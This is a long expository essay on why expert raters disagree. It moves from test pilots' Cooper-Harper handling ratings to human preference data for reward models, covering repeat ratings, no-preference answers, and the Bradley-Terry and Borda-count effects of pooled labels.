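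One remedy is to word the rating scale for the task. Some experimenters had already adapted the older scales to particular kinds of flying, such as tracking a target. McDonnell proposed a plain seven-point scale for general use and suggested that others could build specialised scales from the phrases he had tested. But when the two simulator pilots separately rated the vehicle's response, its ease of control, the demands on the pilot and the effects of its faults, the four ratings mostly rose and fell together. For one type of vehicle, the two pilots' ratings of the demands moved in opposite directions. McDonnell reluctantly concluded that these ratings did not help find what was wrong with a vehicle.

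Pilots also differ in how they use the scale. Some answer its yes-or-no questions in order, while others look for the description that best fits their overall opinion. Bailey and colleagues say that answering the questions in order makes ratings more consistent. One team enforced this with a computer program that showed only the part of the scale each answer led to. Experienced pilots disliked it because they could not compare their choice with the other descriptions.

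### Why an average can mislead

Because the steps between Cooper-Harper ratings may not be equal, an average can even put two aircraft in the wrong order. McDonnell's equal-step scale gives an example. Its values, x, are related to ordinary ratings, R, approximately by

R = 0.11x² + 0.89

Suppose two pilots give aircraft A ratings of 1 and 7 and aircraft B ratings of 3 and 4, where lower is better. The ordinary averages are 4.0 for A and 3.5 for B, so B looks better. Converting the same ratings to the equal-step scale changes A's to 1.0 and 7.5 and B's to 4.4 and 5.3. The averages are then 4.2 for A and 4.8 for B, so A looks better.

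McDonnell nevertheless defended averaging. By this formula, averaging ordinary ratings overstates how bad an aircraft is by 0.11 times the variance of the ratings on the equal-step scale. If pilots differ only because of ambiguous wording, that variance is about 1 and the error is about 0.1 points, which hardly matters. But for aircraft A, the variance is 10.4 and the error is 1.1 points.

A small panel is a bigger problem. McDonnell calculated that showing a one-point difference between two aircraft with 95% confidence takes about 3.5 × R ratings of each, where R is their approximate rating. That is 7 ratings for excellent aircraft rated around 2, but more than 20 for aircraft near the boundary between 6 and 7. These numbers are too low, because they account only for the variation caused by ambiguous wording.

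An average rating can also hide disagreement about whether an aircraft needs improvement. In the CH-53G slalom, the pilots gave two 3s, two 4s and a 6. The average of 4.0 suggests that the helicopter needs improvement, but two of the five pilots thought it was good enough as it was.

Bailey and colleagues recommend examining each rating along with the pilot's comments and the flight data, and using only statistics suited to ordered categories. The median, or middle rating, qualifies because it depends on the order of the ratings and not on the size of the steps between them. Hoefinger and colleagues published averages, but they also gave the highest and lowest ratings and looked into every gap of more than one point.

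They did this in four steps. First, they compared each pilot's rating with the pilot's comments and asked the pilot about any mismatch. Second, they compared the performance the pilot reported with the measured track. If the two differed greatly, the pilot should ideally fly the manoeuvre again. Third, they checked that the wind, visibility and helicopter had been the same for everyone. Fourth, they checked whether the pilots had flown the manoeuvre in the same way.

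### Does a tighter task narrow the spread?

The second of these checks produced a small before-and-after comparison. In the manoeuvre where the helicopter accelerates and then stops, one pilot gave a 5, believing none of the runs was better than adequate. The tracking data showed that the pilot had achieved desired performance. After seeing this, the pilot changed the rating to a 4, and the spread among the five pilots fell from two points to one. The task and its limits had not changed, so the gain came from telling the pilot whether they had met the limits. Bailey and colleagues recommend reporting this to pilots after every task, and say that it can reduce the spread but may not remove it.

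In the hovering task without a load, all five pilots gave a rating of 4 or 5. In the one with a hanging load, they had twice as long to settle into a steady hover, and their ratings ranged from 2 to 4. The ratings varied more under the looser time limit, as Cooper and Harper would expect, but the tasks also differed in load, and the wider range came from a single pilot's 2.

Comparing whole studies gives stronger support. If five pilots' ratings had the typical standard deviation of 1.3 that Taylor and Iliff found, the highest and lowest would be about 3.0 points apart on average. Across the thirteen CH-53G manoeuvres, the average gap between the highest and lowest ratings was no more than 2.0 points. The manoeuvres' average ratings were mostly between 3 and 5, close to the part of the scale where Taylor and Iliff's pilots disagreed most, so the difference is not due to an unusually good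 helicopter.

Exact tasks can't fully explain the CH-53G pilots' agreement. The pilots also used a newer rating scale and flew a real aircraft. Four of them came from the same test centre, and at least one had watched the others fly, so their ratings were not fully independent.

Other evidence counts against Cooper and Harper's claim. Naming a mission did not make Taylor and Iliff's pilots agree more, and set manoeuvres did not clearly make Volvo's test drivers agree more. These are weak tests, because neither a named mission nor a set manoeuvre specifies what level of performance is good enough. The Boeing 777 experiment is a better test, since its pilots were given written performance limits for every task and their ratings on one task still ranged from 2 to 9.

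The limits cover only performance, so two pilots who land in the same place must still judge whether the effort was "moderate" or "considerable", with no numerical limit to separate the two. Bailey and colleagues accept that pilots' experience, training and personal tastes will always produce some disagreement. They expect it mostly with mediocre aircraft and with those whose handling suddenly gets worse when the pilot flies more aggressively.

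### Who decides what is good enough?

Even where a strict limit produces agreement, the pilots may not share an opinion. For landing on a mark, ADS-33 defines desired performance as touching down within 15 centimetres to either side and 30 centimetres lengthwise. Hoefinger and colleagues show CH-53G tracks from two of the pilots, and none met this standard. Pilots in an earlier trial of another large helicopter, the CH-47D, had recommended limits of about 60 and 90 centimetres. A landing that allows a rating of 3 under those limits could therefore restrict the helicopter to a rating no better than 5 under ADS-33.

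The slalom had a similar problem. On the original course the pilots could not reach the 60 knots required for desired performance, so the researchers moved the gates 25 metres further apart. After the trials, Hoefinger's *Evaluation of ADS-33E-PRF Cargo Mission Requirements* proposed changes to six of the manoeuvres.

Some limits follow from the mission. A landing that misses the runway has failed whatever the pilot prefers, so a limit based on the runway's width settles a question of fact. But nothing about a transport helicopter's work makes a limit of 15 centimetres right and one of 60 wrong. Whoever sets such a limit in a standard decides the matter for the pilots. That may be good enough for an engineer who needs to compare aircraft consistently, but it doesn't show that the pilots want the same handling.

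Bailey and colleagues describe a flight programme in which some versions of an aircraft rolled very abruptly. Pilots could achieve desired performance if they moved the controls smoothly and deliberately. Some pilots rated these versions 4, but others rated them 7 because they thought the abrupt response had to be fixed. On a strict reading of the scale, the 7s were mistakes, since a 7 means the pilot cannot achieve even adequate performance. Enforcing the scale's definitions would have brought the ratings together, but some pilots would still have thought the aircraft needed fixing.

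## How can random error, differing preference and an unclear task be told apart?

One round of ratings doesn't show why the raters disagreed, so researchers have to question them again. Repeating the same question measures random error. Allowing "no preference" shows how many choices were forced. Restating the task before asking again shows how much of the disagreement came from unclear instructions.

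### Rating the same glider twice

Some of the best evidence on how steady pilots' opinions are came about by accident. In 1968 Gedeon reported a survey of experienced glider pilots in *The Statistical Treatment of Pilot Opinions on Flying Qualities*, published in 1969. Gedeon hoped to correct both people who doubted that pilots' opinions had much value and pilots who thought their own opinion was the only right one.

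The pilots returned 532 questionnaires on 35 types of glider. Each questionnaire had 31 questions about particular characteristics and 6 about the glider as a whole. The pilots used a reversed version of Cooper's older ten-point scale, with 10 as the best rating.

A few pilots forgot that they had already filled in a questionnaire for a glider and rated the same glider again. This gave Gedeon 348 pairs of ratings, from four pilots and eleven questionnaires. In more than 93% of the pairs, the two ratings were at most one point apart.

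Two different pilots' ratings would have been within one point of each other much less often. Gedeon found that the ratings of a characteristic usually followed roughly a binomial distribution, the pattern you get by tossing a biased coin nine times, counting the heads and adding one. If the average rating is 5.5, this distribution has a standard deviation of 1.5, and two pilots' ratings would be that close only 52% of the time. For an average of 8, the figure is 61%. The ratings Gedeon studied were usually a little less scattered than this, so two pilots were probably within one point somewhat more often, but still far less than 93% of the time. Most of their disagreement therefore seems to have been lasting.

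Only four pilots gave repeat ratings, and they seem to have answered from general experience of each glider rather than immediately after a flight. Their answers show that a settled opinion stays much the same, but not how much a pilot's rating would change after flying the glider again.

Scroggs, Dronfield and Smith (2023), in *Inter- and Intra- Pilot Rating Variability during Dynamic Interface Simulations*, examined ratings from pilots who repeatedly landed a simulated helicopter on various ships, sometimes in the same wind as before. The pilots rated each landing on the Cooper-Harper scale and on a five-point scale of pilot effort. Most of the standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.8 points. The researchers call this fairly high because the pilots hardly ever gave a Cooper-Harper rating outside the range from 2 to 6. They recommend repeating each condition often enough to be confident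 of the result.

Even 0.8 is well below 1.3, the typical standard deviation among Taylor and Iliff's pilots. If the two studies were comparable and the whole 0.8 were random error, that error would account for about 38% of the variance in Taylor and Iliff's ratings (0.8²/1.3²). The one blind repeat test with cars suggested a higher share, about 65%, but it involved only one driver and one car. The share may well differ between vehicles and tasks, and nobody has measured it well for pilots or test drivers.

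A pilot who repeats a flight may fly it differently. If the second landing is less neat, the pilot may honestly give a worse rating, even though neither the aircraft nor the pilot's standards have changed. Someone who judges a recorded trajectory can watch the same recording twice, so any change in the rating comes from the rater.

Recent studies of people judging text from language models have used this kind of exact repeat. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Raters were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they scored how similar two texts were on a five-point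 scale. No repeated score differed from the original by more than one point, though one point is a quarter of the scale's range. Different raters agreed much less well, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.61, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Two groups in one set of ratings

The shape of a set of ratings can also suggest why raters disagree. Gedeon plotted 175 distributions of ratings for the five gliders with the most questionnaires (38 to 70 each). In 14 of them (8%), two overlapping patterns fitted the ratings better than one. All 14 concerned bad characteristics. Gedeon suggests that some pilots thought the fault essential while others attached less importance to it.

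Random error would normally scatter the ratings around one centre, so ratings that form two groups suggest a lasting division between pilots, but they don't show its cause. The pilots might have different preferences, or they might have understood the question differently. For example, half might have taken "stick forces" to mean the forces in a steep turn, and the other half the forces in level flight.

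Ratings that show a single pattern don't rule out lasting differences in preference, because preferences may vary gradually from pilot to pilot instead of dividing them into groups. Detecting two groups also takes dozens of raters, and most panels of test pilots have fewer than ten.

Adding more pilots makes the average rating more precise, whatever the reason for their disagreement. By Gedeon's formula, an average near the middle of the scale has a 90% chance of being within about 1.1 points of its long-run value with five pilots, and within 0.35 points with fifty. But more ratings don't help explain why the pilots disagree, so researchers also need a different kind of answer from them.

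### What one vote from each rater can show

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly what pairwise comparisons can and can't reveal about disagreement. Suppose many pilots compare recordings of a quick pursuit and a smooth pursuit from the fast-jet task. An answer counts as +1 if the pilot prefers the quick pursuit, −1 if the pilot prefers the smooth one and 0 if the pilot has no strict preference.

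Now imagine asking one pilot the same question a great many times and averaging the answers. Call this pilot's average m. It is 1 for someone who always prefers the quick pursuit, −1 for someone who always prefers the smooth one, and close to 0 for someone who keeps changing sides. Saravanan and colleagues use three quantities to describe the whole group of raters:

- The *average direction*, μ, is the mean of m over all raters. It shows which pursuit the group prefers overall, and by how much.
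- The *persistent disagreement*, τ, is the variance of m between raters. It is zero if all the raters lean the same way to the same degree, however erratic their answers are.
- The *no-preference share*, α, is the proportion of answers that are really 0.

Most comparison data contain only forced choices. The rater has to pick one recording, and nobody keeps track of who picked what. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater with no preference then picks at random, like tossing a fair coin. If 60% of the answers favour the quick pursuit and 40% the smooth one, μ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. But very different groups of raters could have produced this split:

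| Raters | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one picks the quick pursuit 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% always prefer the quick pursuit, 40% always prefer the smooth one | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 20% always prefer the quick pursuit, 80% never have a preference | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

In the top row, all the disagreement is random error. In the middle row, there is no random error, and the pilots want different things. In the bottom row, most of the pilots have no preference and were made to choose.

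In all three groups, each vote has a 60% chance of going to the quick pursuit. Any set of anonymous votes is therefore equally likely to come from each group, however many votes are collected. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any method of choosing between two such groups from these votes alone will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

### Comparing raters with each other and with themselves

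Researchers can calculate persistent disagreement if some raters answer the same question twice. They compare the rate of disagreement between two different raters with the rate at which one rater changes their answer.

Forced choices are always +1 or −1, so multiplying two of them gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. If the product averages 1, the answers always agree, and if it averages −1, they never do. In general,

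probability of disagreement = (1 − average product) / 2

For two different raters chosen at random, the answers are independent and each averages μ. Their product therefore averages μ², and

disagreement between raters = (1 − μ²) / 2

For one rater answering twice, each answer averages that rater's own m, so the product averages m². Over the whole group, m² averages μ² + τ, because the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. So

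disagreement within raters = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

When we subtract the second result from the first, μ² cancels out:

disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = τ / 2

In the 60-40 example, μ² is 0.04, so two different raters disagree (1 − 0.04)/2 = 48% of the time. If raters contradict themselves 10% of the time, the difference between the two rates is 0.38 and the persistent disagreement is 0.76. If they contradict themselves 44% of the time, the difference is 0.04 and the persistent disagreement is 0.08. The table gives one possible group of raters for each result.

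| Repeats that differ | Persistent disagreement | A group of raters that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 60% always pick the quick pursuit, 40% always pick the smooth one |
| 10% | 0.76 | 61% pick the quick pursuit 95% of the time, 39% pick the smooth one 95% of the time |
| 44% | 0.08 | 79% pick the quick pursuit 67% of the time, 21% pick the smooth one 67% of the time |
| 48% | 0 | Everyone picks the quick pursuit 60% of the time |

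If pilots give a different verdict on 10% of repeat ratings, the group consists of two camps, and each pilot would nearly always give the same verdict a week later. If they do so on 44%, nearly all the disagreement would remain even if one pilot gave all the ratings.

The formula also limits how much persistent disagreement there could be in the chatbot comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people failed to repeat their choice 32% of the time. Each person judged answers to their own questions, so we don't know how often two people would have disagreed about the same pair. But under Saravanan and colleagues' model, two raters chosen at random can't disagree more than half the time. If the 32% is typical, persistent disagreement could be at most 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36, less than half of the 0.76 in the example. This limit could easily be off by 0.1 or more because it is based on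 only 75 repeats.

Researchers don't need to repeat every question. With 50 repeats of one comparison, the estimate of persistent disagreement would typically be off by about 0.08 if repeats differ 10% of the time and by 0.14 if they differ 44% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell 0.76 from 0.08, but not 0.08 from zero. With a small panel, if researchers square a μ estimated from only ten votes, chance variation in the votes makes μ² too large on average, and the estimate of persistent disagreement comes out about 0.1 too low. They can avoid this by counting directly how many pairs of different raters disagreed.

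### Choices that raters would rather not make

Repeating a comparison can't separate random error from indifference. A pilot who sees no difference between two pursuits and picks one at random each time will give different answers on half the repeats, and so will a pilot who cares about the difference but judges it very unreliably. Offering "no preference" as an answer separates the two cases, as long as raters use it honestly. In the 60-40 example, perhaps 50% would choose the quick pursuit, 30% the smooth one and 20% neither. The average direction would still be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

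Raters who are required to answer sometimes have little opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had scored the same chatbot exchange more than once. One rater had scored a simple exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The rater probably had no opinion but had to enter a number.

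A forced choice can also hide that raters would accept either option. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three chatbot answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each question. For 79% of the 107 questions, at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority. One of the three sets of answers won outright on only 14 questions but was acceptable to a majority on 73. Pilots might likewise find both pursuits good, which would be useful to know before training a controller to avoid one of them.

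It also matters whether indifferent raters choose as if tossing a fair coin. Suppose no pilot has a preference, but when forced to choose, pilots pick the recording they saw first 60% of the time. If the quick pursuit always comes first, it gets 60% of the votes. Saravanan and colleagues show that with an unknown bias of this kind, forced choices don't even reveal which option raters prefer on average. Experimenters can cancel this particular bias by showing each recording first in half of the trials.

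### Denoise, personalise or ask again

Saravanan and colleagues turn the three quantities into a rule. If the no-preference share is above a chosen threshold, researchers should *ask again*, collecting better information before they act. If that share is below the threshold but persistent disagreement is high, they should *personalise*, keeping the different preferences separate. If both are low, they should *denoise*, treating the disagreement as random error and averaging it out.

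Suppose that few pilots in the 60-40 example have no preference. With the threshold of 0.15 that the researchers used for both quantities in a simulation, personalising is the right response to a persistent disagreement of 0.76, and denoising is the right response to one of 0.08. The theory doesn't determine the thresholds, which should depend on how much harm it would do to average away a real preference or to preserve a meaningless one.

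The no-preference share comes first in the rule because the researchers thought it safer to gather more information than to act on forced answers. This may be too cautious for handling. If 40% of pilots say two pursuits are equally good, the experimenter might accept either one.

The simulation used 360 artificial comparisons, divided equally between cases that called for denoising, personalising and asking again. All three groups had the same vote splits. Forced choices alone distinguished the groups no better than guessing, even with 512 votes per comparison. Adding repeats identified the cases for personalising, and adding a "no preference" option identified the cases for asking again. Reliably identifying all three groups required both additions. Because the artificial raters behaved exactly as the theory assumes, the simulation checks the mathematics but provides little evidence of how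 well the rule would work with pilots.

Denoising also relies on random errors cancelling out, which they may not do. Ghafouri and colleagues studied 100 people who had rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. When the researchers removed the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. Part of this may be an effect of the scale's upper end, as with the best and worst aircraft in Taylor and Iliff's experiment. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, removing inconsistent raters can change the result, so it isn't a neutral way to clean data.

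### Lasting differences that are not preferences

High persistent disagreement doesn't prove that raters have different preferences. Saravanan and colleagues say it can come from anything stable about a rater, including how the rater understood the task. Bewley and colleagues' example of experts who mean different things by "smooth" would fit. One pilot may take smooth flying to mean shallow banks, and another to mean few movements of the stick. If both judge consistently, the formula will count the whole difference between them as persistent. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about people who rate chatbots for being "helpful", which some take to mean informative and others emotionally supportive. They conclude that checking raters' consistency can't detect such differences in interpretation.

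Limits of perception can look like either random error or preference. A test driver who can't feel any difference between two cars may guess, which gives inconsistent answers. But a driver who never notices a delay in one car's steering may always choose that car because it is more comfortable, which would look like a stable preference for slow steering. Even experts differ in what they notice, as pairs of airline pilots did when assessing a recorded captain in *Peer Assessment of Aviation Performance* (2015). To find out whether the driver missed the delay, an experimenter could point it out and let the driver try both cars again.

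A fixed bias can also look like a preference. If a rater tends to choose whichever recording comes second and the order is the same both times, the two answers will usually match. If the repeat reverses the order, the rater will usually choose the other recording, so the bias will count as inconsistency.

Memory is a more serious problem for repeats. The formula holds only if each rater judges afresh the second time. Suppose raters judging afresh would contradict themselves 44% of the time, but on half the repeats they remember their earlier answer and give it again. The observed figure falls to 22%, and the calculated persistent disagreement rises from 0.08 to 0.52. By the rule above, the researchers would personalise when they should denoise. Gedeon's pilots apparently forgot that they had filled in the questionnaire, but they may still have remembered their opinion of the glider.

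Waiting longer between ratings makes raters less likely to remember their first ones, but gives them more time to change. A pilot who has practised in the meantime may find the aircraft easier to fly and give it a better rating. This would look like random error, although the pilot's opinion has moved in a definite direction. Researchers can check whether most ratings changed in the same direction, which random error alone would rarely cause. They could also mirror recorded trajectories from left to right, so that the flying is equivalent but harder to recognise.

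A "no preference" answer doesn't necessarily mean the task was unclear, since two pursuits can be equally good for a clear task. Pilots can also be sure of their verdicts on a badly described task, because each has filled in the missing details without noticing. Saravanan and colleagues' basic model groups together ties, refusals and comparisons that the rater finds impossible. They show that offering "equally good" and "can't compare" as separate answers would distinguish ties from impossible comparisons. But neither answer would identify a pilot who confidently judged a different task from everyone else.

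### Reading the disputed cases

Another way to find the causes is to read the items that raters disagreed about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made an early classification of this kind for language models in *Diverging Preferences*, first released in 2024. They used two collections of chatbot comparisons, with about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers. Most pairs had three to five raters. After setting aside pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found opposing preferences in 39% of one collection and 24% of the other.

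The researchers read a sample of these cases and sorted the causes into ten categories under four headings: an underspecified task, the style of the answer, a refusal to answer, and errors. A case could have more than one cause. The request was underspecified in 20% of cases from one collection and 22% from the other. Raters disagreed about the right length for an answer in 38% and 44% of cases, and about errors in 14% and 24%. In one underspecified request, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described such a server and the other imitated its screen, and both were reasonable readings of the request.

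Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes. Their classification is good evidence that taste and unclear requests matter, but it doesn't measure random error, because it relied on features of the answers and not on repeated judgements. A difference in length gives raters something to disagree about, but a rater who chose the shorter answer might choose the longer one three days later. When three of the researchers classified the causes of the same disagreements, their agreement was only moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

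Engineers could read pilots' comments in the same way, and the comments may be more informative than a pair of chatbot answers. In one of Turazza and colleagues' tasks, pilots had to turn a simulated airliner towards its working engine. They all agreed that the aircraft was easy to control, but they flew the turn differently. Turazza and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have interpreted the request differently. This is plausible, and engineers could test it by telling the pilots exactly what was wanted and having them fly the turn again.

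### Restating the task and asking again

The direct test for an unclear task is to fill in the missing details and ask the same raters to judge again. In the pursuit example, the pilots weren't told whether the jet behind was attacking or escorting the other. Before the second round, the experimenter could ask each pilot which they had assumed. If most who assumed an attack had chosen the quick pursuit and most who assumed an escort had chosen the smooth one, the unclear task would explain much of the split.

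The experimenter then asks all the pilots again, telling half of them that the jet is an escort and giving the other half, the comparison group, the original wording. The comparison group is needed because some pilots will change their answers anyway. Suppose that this group stays at 60-40 but 90% of the informed pilots now choose the smooth pursuit. Two informed pilots picked at random would disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), down from 48%, so most of the original disagreement would have come from the missing information. If the informed group also stays at 60-40 and its pilots rarely contradict themselves, the missing information was not the cause, and the pilots probably have different preferences or notice different things.

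The new instructions must specify anything the pilots might otherwise have assumed. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities* recommends a clear mission, clear operating conditions, and repeatable tasks that last long enough to separate an aircraft's first reaction to the controls from its steady behaviour. Otherwise, a pilot who judges only the first reaction could disagree with one who waits for the aircraft to settle.

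Clearer instructions don't always increase agreement. Pilots who all gave an aircraft the same middling rating when the task was vague may disagree once they know what the aircraft is for. Naming a mission may have had this effect on some of Taylor and Iliff's pilots.

Like a strict performance limit, a restated task can hide a real difference in preference if the new instructions specify how much each quality should count, for example by ranking smoothness above speed. The test works only if the instructions supply facts about the task, such as that the jet is an escort, and leave the pilots to decide how to weigh the qualities.

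## What does a reward model learn from experts who disagree?

*Pooled labels* are judgements from several raters combined into one dataset without recording who gave each one. A reward model trained on them learns a single score for each trajectory, so it cannot represent two camps of experts who want different things. It produces one compromise ranking, which may be the larger camp's, and treats every answer that contradicts it as a mistake. The evidence for this comes from mathematics, simulations and chatbots, because nobody seems to have tested this with a group of pilots.

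### Learning to fly from a known formula

Bewley and colleagues start from the view that there is no unambiguous model of good aircraft handling. Their fast-jet study uses two tasks besides Chase. In Follow, the other jet flies straight and level, and the learning program has to turn onto that jet's path and stay on it. In Land, the program starts at a random height and angle to one side of the runway and has about 25 seconds to make a safe approach. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) had already used the same three tasks.

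Each time the program flies the task, an evaluator compares the new trajectory with some randomly chosen earlier ones. The program then updates its reward model from all the comparisons so far and tries to fly in a way that earns a higher score from it. The main experiments used up to 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories.

The reward model is a *reward tree*, which Bewley and Lecue introduced in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. A tree is a series of yes-or-no rules, such as whether the aircraft is below a height of 50. Each path through the rules ends in a *leaf*, which gives a fixed reward for every second the aircraft spends there. To build the tree, the program first uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a total score for each trajectory. A leaf's reward is the average score of the trajectories that passed through it, weighted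 by how long they stayed. The program keeps adding whichever rule most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, then prunes the rules that contribute little. Unlike a neural network, the finished tree is short enough for a pilot to read.

The researchers used a known formula in place of the expert, so they could check what the program had learned. The table shows how much performance the program lost by learning from comparisons instead of from the formula itself. A loss of 100% would mean flying at random.

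| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0% | 12% |
| Chase | −3% | 4% |
| Land | 1% | 5% |

(These are medians of ten runs. The negative figure means that the learned reward trained the program slightly better than the formula did.)

The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves. It included the rule about staying above 50, and the program broke that rule in only 8 of 500 flights. But the tree missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other jet, and the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. So a tree can leave out one of the evaluator's criteria even when the evaluator never makes a mistake.

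The researchers also made the artificial evaluator choose the lower-scoring trajectory some of the time. Performance held up until about 20% of the answers were wrong, which they consider promising for learning from real people. But these errors were random departures from one known formula, so they tended to cancel out. The experiments did not test what happens when 20% of the answers come from a second evaluator with a different formula, which would pull consistently in another direction. Bewley and colleagues expect any realistic use to involve several experts, and suggest learning a separate reward function for each.

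### Real pilots and drivers

Later studies have used real people but have not dealt with disagreement among experts. *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, Bewley's 2024 thesis, reports tests of reward trees with real human feedback, but only on benchmark tasks, and leaves thorough user evaluations in real-world domains to future work.

Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, had test pilots at Turkish Aerospace fly loops, barrel rolls and other manoeuvres in a simulator. They recorded one trajectory for each manoeuvre and trained a program to follow it using a hand-written reward. The reward also penalised abrupt control changes, so the engineers decided how much smoothness should count. For some manoeuvres they replaced the pilot's recording with an idealised version, which they describe as free of noise. Some of what they removed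 may have been the pilot's style, which can't be distinguished from noise in a single recording.

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), only one person supplied the preferences, giving 1,000 usable verdicts on pairs of simulated drone flights. The whole process, including training, took less than five hours, and a real drone then performed the loops. The same person had earlier written a reward formula for the manoeuvre. Excluding ties, the formula agreed with the person's verdicts only 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

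Merk and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the formula, because people judge a manoeuvre by its smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to write down. That is probably part of the explanation. But nobody repeated the comparisons to measure the person's random error, and the program was designed to choose some pairs that were hard to predict, which would also lower agreement. Merk and colleagues leave a study with several raters to future work.

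Research on driving usually fixes the driving style before collecting data. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) trained separate reward models for fast, aggressive and timid driving in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For the aggressive and timid styles, the researchers themselves compared 118 pairs of recordings. In *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), five professional annotators chose which of two trajectories better matched a stated style. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) used 22 laps of a handling track by advanced drivers who had been told to drive either comfortably or quickly. None of these studies had to decide between drivers who disagreed about which style was better.

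### Three pursuits and two camps

Suppose many experts compare three recordings from Chase: a fast pursuit, a smooth one and one in between. 55% of the experts rank them fast, middle, smooth, and the other 45% rank them in the reverse order. Each expert always answers according to their own ranking, so the answers split 55 to 45 whichever two recordings they compare.

The Bradley-Terry model looks for the three scores that make these answers most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so the middle pursuit can have a score of 0. Because the splits are symmetrical, the fast pursuit then gets some score x and the smooth one −x. With β set to 1, the best x satisfies

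1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ) = 0.55 + 0.55

The left side is the sum of the fast pursuit's predicted vote shares against the other two, and the right side is the sum of its actual shares. The solution is about 0.134.

| Comparison | Experts who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or middle | 55% | 53.3% |
| Middle or smooth | 55% | 53.3% |
| Fast or smooth | 55% | 56.7% |

The three scores are close, but a program that maximises the score will fly the fast pursuit every time, even though 45% of the experts like it least.

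Developers of language models usually soften this effect by penalising a program for moving too far from its original behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the result. The program's new probability of choosing each option is its original probability multiplied by e^(k × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here k sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the three pursuits start out equally likely and k is 1, the program flies the fast one 38% of the time, the middle one 33% and the smooth one 29%. If k is 20, it flies the fast one 93% of the time, even though the experts were nearly tied.

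Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training the model. The fast pursuit then wins all its comparisons, and the data look the same as if the experts had been unanimous.

### The Borda count

The fast pursuit's win follows from a general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is an option's average share of the votes against each of the other options. The fast pursuit gets 55% against both of the others, so its count is 0.55. The middle one gets 45% against the fast one and 55% against the smooth one, so its count is 0.50. The smooth one gets 45% against both, so its count is 0.45.

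Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If the model's predicted average share for the fast pursuit is below the actual one, raising the pursuit's score makes the observed answers more probable. The fit is therefore complete only when the predicted and actual averages match for every option. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores must rank the options by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited answers, a free choice of score for each option and comparisons drawn evenly from all the options.

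The model follows the majority when there are only two options, as *Differential Voting* (2026) points out, but it can go against the majority when there are more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head. The fast pursuit would lose this way if the minority ranked the middle pursuit first, the smooth one second and the fast one last.

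| | Fast | Middle | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ranks smooth, middle, fast | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Minority ranks middle, smooth, fast | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Same as the row above, with ten near-identical fast recordings | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the second row, the fast pursuit still beats each of the others by 55 to 45, but the model now ranks the middle one first because everyone prefers it to the smooth one. The minority moved the fast pursuit out of first place by changing their answer about the other two. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Experts whose true favourite is the smooth pursuit could claim to prefer the middle one to it, and would get the middle one instead of the fast one.

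In the third row, the experts' preferences are unchanged, but the dataset contains ten nearly identical fast recordings, and the experts split evenly when comparing them with each other. Most of the middle pursuit's comparisons are now with a fast one, and it loses each of these by 55 to 45, so the fast pursuit ranks first again. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the Halpern survey describes, proved that Bradley-Terry scores are sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, and proposed giving less weight to options that have many similar alternatives. The problem could easily arise in a loop like the fast-jet study's, because a program learning to score well on its current reward model will tend to produce many similar flights.

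Reward models can also go wrong because they score flights nobody has compared by giving related trajectories related scores. Ge and colleagues, also in the survey, proved that a model that scores options by a weighted sum of known features can rank one option above another that every rater prefers. The proof does not cover reward trees, but a tree also links the scores of different trajectories through the leaves they share.

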